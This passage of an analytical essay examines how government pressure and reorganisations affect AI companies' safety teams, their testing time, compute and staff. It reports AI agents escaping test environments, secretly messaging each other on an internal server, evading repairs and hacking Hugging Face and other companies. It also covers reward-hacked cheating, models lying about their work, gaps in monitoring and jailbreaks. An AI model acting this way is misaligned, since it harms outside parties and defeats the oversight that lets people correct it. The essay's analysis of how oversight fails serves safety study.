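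The government also kept some of its business with Anthropic. In April, around the time the Washington court refused to suspend the designation, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong hacking abilities. Officials at one agency may badly want a model that another agency calls a threat, which gives a company some room to resist pressure.

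OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the sanction. It said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It said it would run the models in the cloud, with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff involved. Amodei told his employees the safeguards were "safety theater". A few days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added clearer wording on the surveillance of Americans.

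If OpenAI's description is accurate, its safety staff gained more practical control over military use than Anthropic's had, because they could run safeguards on the system itself. The Pentagon got a supplier that accepted its "lawful use" principle. The safeguards' usefulness depends on what happens when they block something a commander considers lawful, and no outsider has seen such a case.

Employees of OpenAI and Google signed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, in their personal capacities, according to Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 people who work in AI warned that the sanctions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. The signatories had an interest in the outcome, but they were also describing their own workplaces.

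### Too careless in August, too alarming in October

In 2026, members of Congress complained that AI companies had been careless and also that they talked too much about danger. On 10 August, House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 signed the one to Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). They asked OpenAI how it had monitored its agents and whether any had evaded its controls. They asked Anthropic, whose agents had reportedly hacked three companies, which precautions it had added since.

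As the minority party, the Democrats could not compel answers by themselves. But they asked questions that a security team would want its own management to ask. Reuters had reported that monitoring was switched off during some earlier OpenAI tests. A security manager who had been asking for a bigger monitoring budget could now cite the letter from members of Congress to support the request.

In September, several Anthropic employees said publicly that AI might kill everyone, after their colleague Jacob Coxon resigned over the danger. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, including a compulsory "kill switch" and a pause on advanced AI. Republican leaders showed no sign of acting quickly. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make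 such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

On 5 October, Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" to AI and asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to buy its shares while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher who had put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10% (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*). Moreno also wanted Amodei to talk more about how AI could defend the country.

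A company can answer both complaints by tightening its monitoring and toning down its public warnings. Tighter monitoring would improve safety, but milder warnings might give the public a less honest picture of what the company's researchers think.

### What staff put in writing

Government officials have used the words of AI company staff against their employers. Moreno's letter did this, and Michael's memorandum on Anthropic cited public statements by the chief executive "and others associated with the company". Government lawyers later relied on a leaked message from Amodei to his employees. A safety researcher who knows this may reasonably hesitate to post an estimate of the probability of disaster, or even to share one in a work chat.

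The effect on a team's documents is harder to establish, so this paragraph is inference. After a letter from Congress, a company will probably ask its lawyers to review anything that could reach a committee or a court. Lawyers tend to prefer narrow, factual wording. They would probably accept "the agent reached three external systems" but object to "we had no idea this was possible", even though an engineer would learn more from the second about what went wrong. Staff may also discuss the worst findings on a call and write down only the conclusion, so the next team can't learn from them.

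Government scrutiny can also lead safety teams to keep better records. A team that expects questions about an escaped agent has a reason to save the logs, note who approved the test and write down when monitoring was on. An outside request especially helps staff who have been asking for this without success. Whether scrutiny improves records more than it discourages candour probably depends on what officials ask for. Questions about logs lead companies to keep better ones, but staff are likely to express fewer opinions if officials demand that the company explain what an employee thinks.

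New state laws require developers to publish safety frameworks, and California also penalises companies that break their own. A precise promise, such as "we will test every model for two weeks", then becomes a legal risk, while a promise to test "as appropriate" is nearly impossible to break. A safety team could lose some of its best internal rules if the company replaces them with vaguer ones. The penalty could also help the team, because an executive who wants to skip a promised test now has to consider the fine.

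### Racing other countries

A government that wants its companies to beat foreign rivals may object to anything that slows them down. In July 2025, the US administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, subtitled "Winning the Race". A month earlier, the Commerce Department had changed the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which tests companies' models, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Company safety teams that dealt with the institute when it focused on safety now have a government partner that also promotes the industry.

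Companies use the same argument. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws, arguing in part that such laws could weaken America's position against China. An executive can make a similar argument to a safety team that asks for another month.

In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the more teams mind losing, the less safety they choose. A government that treats second place as a national defeat makes its own companies mind losing more, and if the rival government does the same, companies in both countries take more risk. But governments can also agree on limits and enforce them, which the model leaves out.

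### Political content in China

Chinese rules, unlike American law, give a company's safety staff the job of keeping political content acceptable to the state. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid output that incites people to subvert the state or undermines national unity. A company that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. The rules do not cover systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China.

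A technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, turns these duties into tests. It lists 31 risks, including discrimination, the theft of trade secrets and eight kinds of political offence. Companies need at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. A model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set, on subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by having its model avoid all political questions.

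The standard also tells companies to watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps someone make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these behaviours. Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning implies that a team with limited time will work on the political tests first. A national standard that replaced the document in November 2025 kept much the same approach.

The results of government pressure are visible in how models answer political questions. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, 2026) compared Chinese and foreign models' answers to more than a hundred questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. Safety staff may not be responsible for all of the difference, because the models also learned from Chinese text that censors had already filtered.

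Political control does not seem to make a model hard to misuse. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre has a stake in making American AI look good, and DeepSeek has since released newer models.

Chinese safety staff also do work other than adjusting political answers for the government. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to set up safety teams and to test their own models by attacking them. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, noted that these promises closely resembled those of Western companies. In the US, an executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, so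 American companies can also find themselves adjusting political answers for the government. The order applies only to what agencies buy, whereas the Chinese rules apply to almost every chatbot the public can use.

### Lobbying

AI companies also try to change what governments ask of them, and a company's safety staff can publicly disagree with its lobbyists about the same law. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the state's power to act before harm occurred, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies, including some from OpenAI, urged the governor to sign the bill, but he vetoed it.

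On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress ("Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash", October 2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

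The "imminent" test would have mattered most to internal safety teams. Many of the dangers they study, such as a model that hides its goals, are uncertain and may take years to cause harm. A court would struggle to call such a danger imminent, so the company and its staff would still decide whether to release the model. A reasonable argument for a high bar is that officials who can block models on weak evidence could also block them for political reasons. Anthropic had just spent seven months in court over a similar issue.

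A company's policy aims could influence its safety findings in either direction. A company that wants light regulation benefits from reassuring results, while one that wants strict rules for everybody, or wants to be seen as the responsible choice, may benefit from alarming ones. Staff could influence the findings without falsifying anything, by choosing which test to run next, which result to put in the summary, or whether to call a borderline model dangerous. The risk grows when the people who write the findings work beside the people who lobby. Google has moved its responsibility team into global affairs, the division that deals with governments.

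The closest documented dispute concerns economics rather than safety. WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to jobs, and that one economist, Tom Cunningham, had left after telling colleagues that the team was under pressure to advocate for the company. OpenAI disputed this and said it had broadened the team's work. If the report is right, the same could happen to a safety team whose results make a bill harder to pass.

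No public evidence shows that a company changed a safety finding to suit its lobbying. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra supported its call for national rules, but it also committed the company to burdensome restrictions on its own model, so lobbying seems an unlikely motive for the rating. Suspicion is more reasonable when a finding puts no burden on the company and supports a policy it already wanted. Outsiders can check such a finding only if they can repeat the test, so a company that publishes its methods along with its conclusions can defend itself much better.

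## Where the team sits in the company

When a company moves a safety team to another division, the team's work may change even if its mandate stays the same, because a new manager controls its priorities, budget and promotions. If the mandate is "catastrophic risks", for example, the manager largely decides whether the team spends most of a year on biological weapons or on models that hide their goals.

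The manager also hears bad news first. Suppose a tester finds, four days before a launch, that a model sometimes lies about the work it has done. A manager with no stake in the launch will probably pass the finding upwards and let someone else decide whether it justifies a delay, but one who is also responsible for the launch has to make that decision alone and might ask the tester to run the test again. Repeating the test is often good science, but it also uses up the four days left before the launch.

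Putting safety and research under one person changes who finds out about disagreements between them. If they have separate heads, a serious dispute has to go to someone above both. A joint head can end the dispute without anyone more senior learning of it.

### Three places to put a team

AI companies have set up separate safety teams, placed safety staff inside research groups, and put safety staff under policy and legal executives.

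A safety team that is separate from the developers has its own head and no model to launch. If it covers every kind of catastrophic risk, it can also compare results across those risks. But it has to ask developers for nearly everything it needs, from saved copies of a model to an explanation of what changed in last week's training. Developers who are busy, or who expect trouble, can be slow to answer.

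Safety staff embedded in research sit in the meetings where engineers plan the training, and they can change it when a test goes badly, usually without having to ask. But their boss usually has a model to deliver. The multitask model implies that it is better to give shipping and safety to different people, but separating the roles helps less if both people depend for promotion on someone the company rewards mainly for shipping.

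A team that reports to policy or legal executives doesn't answer to the people who build the models, and it can look at many products at once. Its closest colleagues deal with regulators and lawsuits, so it may become very good at spotting risks to the company, which only partly overlap with risks to everyone else.

| Where the team sits | Access to unfinished models | Independence | View of risks that cross subjects |
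|---|---|---|---|
| Separate team | Depends on developers' cooperation | High, if its head reports to someone above the developers | Good, if one team covers all the risks |
| Inside research | Best | Low, because developers and safety staff share managers | Patchy, unless someone has the job of combining results |
| Under policy or legal | Usually worst | High from developers, low from the company's political and legal interests | Wide across products, but less technical |

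Some dangers take more than one kind of expert to assess. An AI agent that attacks another company needs the skill to break in, which cyber testers measure, and a willingness to ignore its limits, which alignment researchers study. The attack on Hugging Face involved both. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in May, agents in training began leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. An internal team noticed some of this activity late that month.

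When the server broke down in early July, the security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. These repairs were sensible for an ordinary security problem, but the leaders running the response did not realise that the agents had been cooperating. By 8 July the agents had made a new message board, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems. A single team covering both hacking and alignment would have been more likely to recognise the cooperation, if it had received the reports from May.

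### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023, and the company eventually stopped looking for a successor. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), it replaced his division with three teams: Safety Systems, which worked on releasing models safely; Preparedness, which assessed the models' dangers; and Superalignment, which studied how to align future AI more intelligent than humans.

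OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its work across other research groups. Leike publicly gave his reasons for leaving, one of which is quoted in the title of The Verge's report, *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but the team received only 1% or 2%, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Tech Brew.

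An article in Lawfare took the departures as evidence that OpenAI had really abandoned its safety work, arguing that people who sincerely think AI could be deadly would not otherwise give up perhaps the best place to prevent this. It allowed that the researchers might not believe their own warnings, or that OpenAI might have learned that its models would never be so dangerous and so no longer needed the team. The weak step is the claim that OpenAI was perhaps the best place for this work. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and carried on with similar research, so he may simply have thought that a rival would support it better, which is a milder criticism of OpenAI than saying it had abandoned the work.

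Three heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team each held the job for less than a year. OpenAI moved the first, Aleksander Madry, to other work in July 2024, and The Star (2024) quotes Altman's announcement that two colleagues would take over "as part of unifying our safety work". One of them, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to take the job in February 2026 and no longer held it by August.

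The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Miles Brundage, who led the team, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI divided its members among other teams. He wrote that neither the world nor any leading AI company was ready for AGI, and he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, OpenAI disbanded the team even though its leaders accepted that the company was not ready.

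A month earlier, Altman had announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere, which OpenAI confirmed. Descriptions of the team's purpose differ. Platformer writes that it promoted OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, while Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a company description about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The first could be internal communications and the second sounds like technical safety work, so outsiders can't easily tell what OpenAI lost. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and announced five months later that he was leaving.

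### One vice president for research and safety

The reporting line above OpenAI's remaining safety staff grew longer during 2026. In March, responsibility for safety passed from Sam Altman, the chief executive, to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security went to Greg Brockman, the president, according to a report in The Information summarised in Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. In July, Chen merged safety with research under Mia Glaese, who reports to him. If both accounts are right, the head of safety reported to the chief executive in February, and by the summer there were two executives between them.

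Chen explained the merger to staff in a memo seen by Maxwell Zeff of WIRED. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told WIRED that safety staff would now be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. His point about rising demands was fair, because that same week OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, which the company said misbehaved in some worrying ways compared with earlier models.

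Stan counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI has put its safety organisation under a research leader. A newsletter article, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, argues that this structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left. The title is slightly unfair to Glaese, who was already head of alignment and knows safety work well. But the reporting line could outlast her, and her successor might have spent a whole career making models more capable.

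The merger also came during a large turnover of senior staff. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving in the same week as Achiam. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists Sandhini Agarwal, who previously led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, among the departures. One source told Axios that OpenAI was finally clearing out underperforming leaders, but the article doesn't apply this to the safety staff in particular.

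### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for repeating the report and said that, as far as it understood, the only change was that Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. Constantin noted that the Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

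Neither side disputes that the work continues under separate leaders for each subject. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether several leaders with the same boss are still a team. Who compares the leaders' results matters more for safety. A head of preparedness could make this comparison a main task, whereas Saachi Jain, the head of safety, has to fit it in alongside other duties. Constantin's article concludes that no single team has a complete view any more, while OpenAI's reply implies that one person does.

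Brockman defended the wider restructuring on much the same grounds as Chen, saying in a statement quoted in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* that it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The company's "streamlining" before a share sale is a less flattering reason, but the two are compatible, because a merger can both save managers' salaries and improve coordination.

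### Google moves its testers towards policy

In late August 2026, Google told about 90 responsibility staff that they would move from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, to global affairs, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026). The staff test Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and study how chatbots affect users psychologically.

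Some of the staff being moved told managers that the move would leave them less independent and less informed about what the developers of Gemini, Google's main model, were building. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also mentions a worry that they would become worse at finding risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Google turned down some who asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind. It said it made the move because responsibility teams can do more for safety across all its models and products when they work more closely together.

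Two years earlier, in April 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that Responsible AI teams from its research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had also recently moved other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety group, so it was already placing some teams closer to the models and others closer to other safety staff. Both are worth having, and Google seems to have changed its mind about which it needed more.

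In 2022, Google moved its Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed projects against the company's AI principles, into the compliance unit within global affairs. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that some members objected, fearing they would end up protecting Google more than its customers. Google called the move "more centralized governance" and later split the team up.

The 2026 move may have been part of a wider centralisation at Google rather than a decision about safety. Weeks earlier, Demis Hassabis had stopped being DeepMind's chief executive, and Google did not appoint a successor. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence as power shifted to Google's headquarters in California.

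The testers did gain some independence from the people whose models they test. Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, now heads their reporting line in place of Koray Kavukcuoglu, who is under pressure to ship a late model. Google describes Walker's work as a mix of technology, policy and legal issues. An alarming result could therefore reach the people who lobby against new rules before it reaches anyone who can retrain the model. The forum that approves launches is still at DeepMind, so the result also has to be passed from one division to another.

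Other companies have closed teams. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023 but kept a central Office of Responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most of its members to generative AI products.

### Embedding or separation

Embedding safety staff works best where they can fix what they find. OpenAI discovered that one training run behind the Hugging Face attack had rewarded agents for increasingly elaborate cheating, and that agents had begun messaging each other without permission during training. Part of its remedy is new training that rewards a model for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely. Only people who can change the training can make this kind of fix, and it is easiest early on. A team that first sees a model three weeks before launch can do little except object or ask for a filter.

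Separation matters more when the right response to a finding is to wait, because a separate team can more easily hold its position. Suppose a test suggests that a model could help someone make a weapon, but the evidence is mixed. An embedded tester has to argue with the colleagues who built the model, and perhaps with the manager who writes the tester's performance review. Even without feeling any pressure, the tester might give way after months of seeing the model as its builders do.

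But stubbornness doesn't give a team influence. OpenAI's Superalignment team was separate, yet it apparently didn't get the computing power the company had promised. Separate teams are also easy to close, as OpenAI's record shows. Safety staff spread across a company's research groups would be harder to remove, but outsiders would be less likely to notice if the company gradually gave them other work.

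The arguments for embedding and separation mostly apply to different jobs. People who train models to behave better need to work close to the training, while those who judge whether a model is safe enough need a boss who isn't responsible for launching it, as some other high-risk industries require. A company could embed the first group with its developers, keep the second separate, and give the second a right to access any model or log it asks for. OpenAI has instead put both groups under one vice president, and Google has moved its testers away from the developers and closer to its lobbyists.

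Under this split, the judges would know less about each model than the people who trained it, and would sometimes delay a launch over a problem that an insider could have quickly explained. That seems acceptable for the rare decisions where a mistake could be catastrophic, but not for routine updates.

### What would show that a reorganisation had weakened safety

Measuring the effect of the change would require comparing the team's work before and after it. Useful measures include how long testers had each model, how often their findings changed a release, how quickly the company acted on early warnings, and how many dangers outsiders found that internal staff had missed. Companies publish few of these figures. Even with all of them, the cause would be hard to establish. If OpenAI's testing time fell after July 2026, the cause could be the merger or the faster releases that led Chen to merge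 the teams.

The most concrete figure available comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety there and only about 16 were left. He also said that the company was marginalising people who focused on the subject. This was one critic's estimate, and departures can cause a reorganisation as well as follow from one. OpenAI, for example, closed its Superalignment team after the team's leaders had left. Still, losing nearly half of its specialists would weaken almost any team, though the count doesn't show that any particular decision was worse as a result.

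The Hugging Face attack was a clear safety failure, but the merger and the change to Preparedness can't explain why OpenAI missed the first signs in May and early July, because both came later. The March reorganisation is a more likely cause. It put safety and security under different executives two months before the agents' first message, and the information then didn't get from an internal team to the people handling a security incident. But OpenAI's account doesn't identify the team that saw the messages, and no public evidence connects the failure to the new reporting lines.

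Within weeks of the merger and days of the reported disbanding, OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical. This is some evidence against the idea that the summer's changes crippled its safety work, because a badly weakened safety organisation would have been less likely to reach such an expensive conclusion. However, Astra's abilities were hard to miss, and hacking is a single subject with its own leader. A model that looked only moderately worrying in each of two subjects, but was dangerous because of the combination, would be a much harder test of the new structure, and no such case is public.

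## Time, computing power, staff and access

A safety team can keep its mandate, its leader and its place in the company and still be unable to do its job. Suppose the team has to check whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. If the team gets a model on Monday and the company launches it on Friday, the team can run its automated tests, and the company can truthfully say that the team tested the model. But the team can't arrange a laboratory study or give outside experts much time with the model.

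### From months to days

OpenAI gave testers about six months with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. GPT-4o followed in May 2024, and The Washington Post reported two months later that the company had compressed its safety tests into about a week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. The company replied that it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

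In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its testing times. Eight people, including employees and outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally get several months, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. The business site Outsource Accelerator reports that former employees also objected that OpenAI tested earlier checkpoints instead of the models it released. If training continues after the test, the released model may have abilities that nobody has measured.

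Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests faster, and that the checkpoints were practically identical to the released models.

Automation works well for some tests, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. It helps much less when people have to learn slowly what a model can do. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. But a model that differs only slightly from its predecessor doesn't need six months of new tests, and a company that releases several models a year couldn't spend that long on each one anyway.

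Companies still don't routinely publish how many days their testers get. OpenAI got its first alarming results for Astra in early August 2026 and settled on the "Critical" rating by 1 September, so it spent at least three weeks on the question of hacking alone. Astra was an exceptional model, and a routine update probably gets less time. The US government may end up setting a minimum for some models. *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) describes a White House framework that would give federal officials up to 30 days to review the most advanced models before wider release. A company's own testers could also use that time.

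Time also matters because tests become too easy as models improve, and someone has to build new ones. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of how well a model works by itself. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, an outside organisation that examines AI models and companies' safety claims, found that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that the model couldn't easily replace junior researchers. Asking people who use the model every day is sensible, but the views of 16 colleagues are weak evidence for a judgement about catastrophic risk.

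Developers are meanwhile speeding up. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's published figures. If models arrive faster while good tests still take months to design, testers will fall behind even if nobody shortens their schedule.

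### How much a short test can miss

Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, describes an audit of the model's behaviour over 3,200 sessions. That sounds thorough, and for common problems it is. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of sessions, the chance that n sessions will reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An audit of 3,200 sessions has about a 96% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs in one session in 1,000. If the behaviour occurs in one session in 10,000, the chance falls to 27%, and the testers would need about 30,000 sessions to raise it to 95%. If customers ran a million sessions a day, they would encounter the rarer behaviour about 100 times daily.

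This calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because auditors deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour and should see it more often than customers do. But it also assumes, too optimistically, that the auditor recognises the behaviour and that the model acts the same in a test as it would elsewhere. More time helps with differences between test and normal behaviour only if testers use it to make the tests more realistic, which takes longer than running the same test again.

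### A fifth of the computing power

Safety researchers need computing power because many of their ideas are useful only if they work on large models. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for instance, studied whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, which requires training and running the stronger one. In July 2023, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this effort.

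For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the company's Superalignment team, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and the team's share was far below what had been promised. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on weak models supervising stronger ones, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

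Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources listed several possible readings, which differ widely because OpenAI was growing so fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the company's computing capacity rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. The table applies three readings to those estimates, using the 2023 figure as a stand-in for what OpenAI had "secured" by July 2023, which may have included chips on order.

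| Reading of the promise | Chips for safety (H100-equivalents) | Share of 2023 capacity | Share of 2024 capacity | Share of 2025 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 chips in each of four years | 20,600 | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 5% in each of four years | 5,150 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 1% in each of the first three years, the rest in the fourth | 1,030 at first | 1% | 0.3% | 0.06% |

Even on the most generous reading, OpenAI's pledge of computing power would have given safety work only about 1% of the company's capacity by 2025. A fifth of its 2025 capacity would have been about 340,000 chips, over 16 times as many.

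The New Yorker later reported a figure of 1% or 2%. That would be a severe shortfall under the first reading but on schedule under the third. Under the third reading, OpenAI would have provided most of the computing power in the fourth year, which began in July 2026, more than two years after it disbanded the team.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. In a letter to US senators that summer, it wrote that it had always intended the 20% for safety work across the company and was keeping the commitment. The original announcement had introduced the new team and the 20% in the same passage, so people understandably linked the two. The letter did not give the amount of computing power that safety work had received, and "safety work across the company" can include a lot of routine testing that OpenAI would have had to do anyway.

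Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive but Altman returned. Another said the team had struggled from the start. The sources thought only Sutskever had enough influence to win arguments over chips, so the team's budget depended heavily on his standing with colleagues.

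There was also a scientific disagreement. When Jan Leike, the other leader, resigned and complained about the shortage, Altman and Greg Brockman answered that OpenAI would emphasise testing the models it was building over theoretical ways to make future ones safe. A company can reasonably change its mind about which research is promising, but if OpenAI had, it could have told the team and the public that the promise no longer applied.

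In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put safety research at about 6% of the company's computing power, based on one week in July. IT之家 reports Anthropic's warning that the share doesn't show the total effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model. The 6% could therefore be everything the safety researchers wanted or half of it. It would be more useful to know what proportion of their requests the company refused and how long they waited for the rest. Kahn's account of the Superalignment team is damaging more because of the refused requests than because of the percentage.

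### Staff, and why counting them tells little

A company can replace experienced researchers who leave, but it loses their knowledge of which experiments failed and why. Fortune lists eight OpenAI researchers who left in 2024 after Sutskever and Leike, including John Schulman, one of the company's founders. Three of the eight, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, had worked on the Superalignment paper of December 2023. Counting the two leaders, at least five of the paper's twelve authors had left within nine months. OpenAI still had the paper and the code, but a new team would have needed a long time to get to where the old one stopped.

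A team can also have too few people to review the evidence it collects. At Anthropic, AI systems check the work of the company's own AI agents afterwards and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. The roughly 50 with the highest priority go to a human reviewer. Someone who read 20 transcripts a day would read 100 in a working week, so reading every flagged transcript would take about 1,000 people.

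Hiring 1,000 people to review the flags would make little sense, since most are probably false alarms and the AI systems do the first sorting. But a small staff doesn't check the sorting itself. If the system regularly gives a certain kind of sabotage a low priority, no human will see it. Reviewers could detect this by also reading a random sample of the low-priority transcripts. A few dozen a week would be enough to catch a frequent mistake, though not a rare one.

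Automation also makes headcount a poor measure of how much safety work a company does. Anthropic used to rely partly on a "bug bounty", which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as many serious problems in its chemical and biological weapons filters as the bounty's hundreds of participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system. The company had compared the system with bounties that ran from April to September on its biological weapons filters.

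A count of people would not have shown this improvement, and would even have shown a decline if Anthropic had then run fewer bounties. Still, Anthropic itself set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. The company also wants to be ready for state-sponsored attackers, who may be much better than bounty hunters.

Spending is also an unreliable measure of safety work, because a company can pay a famous researcher a very large sum or spend millions of dollars running a test on which a model reached the top score long ago. A company that wants to report a large safety budget can count all the alignment work that also improves its product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't regularly publish their safety headcounts or budgets, and a published total would mean little without a list of the jobs it covered.

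### Models and logs

Testers investigating an incident need the model's reasoning and a record of every action it took. With only a chat window, or even a version of the model that rarely refuses, they can establish that something went wrong but may never learn why.

Sometimes there is no record to examine because the activity was not monitored. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, such as training its most advanced models and using them inside the company. It did not monitor every training run or other use in which a model had tools. Monitoring has an overhead of about 20%, so limiting it was a reasonable way to save computing power as long as OpenAI was right about where the danger lay.

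A company can also withhold its safety procedures from its own staff. A former OpenAI employee said in 2025 that, even while working there, they found it hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept its promises and who was responsible. Without that information, employees would struggle to notice that a test is missing.

Even when a company gives an outside organisation access, the public sees less than that organisation does. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had close access to Anthropic and examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".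 This reason is plausible, because a rival would want to know which uses of AI save the most research time. But the same details would help outsiders judge how fast Anthropic's safety staff have to work to keep up.

### What security costs researchers

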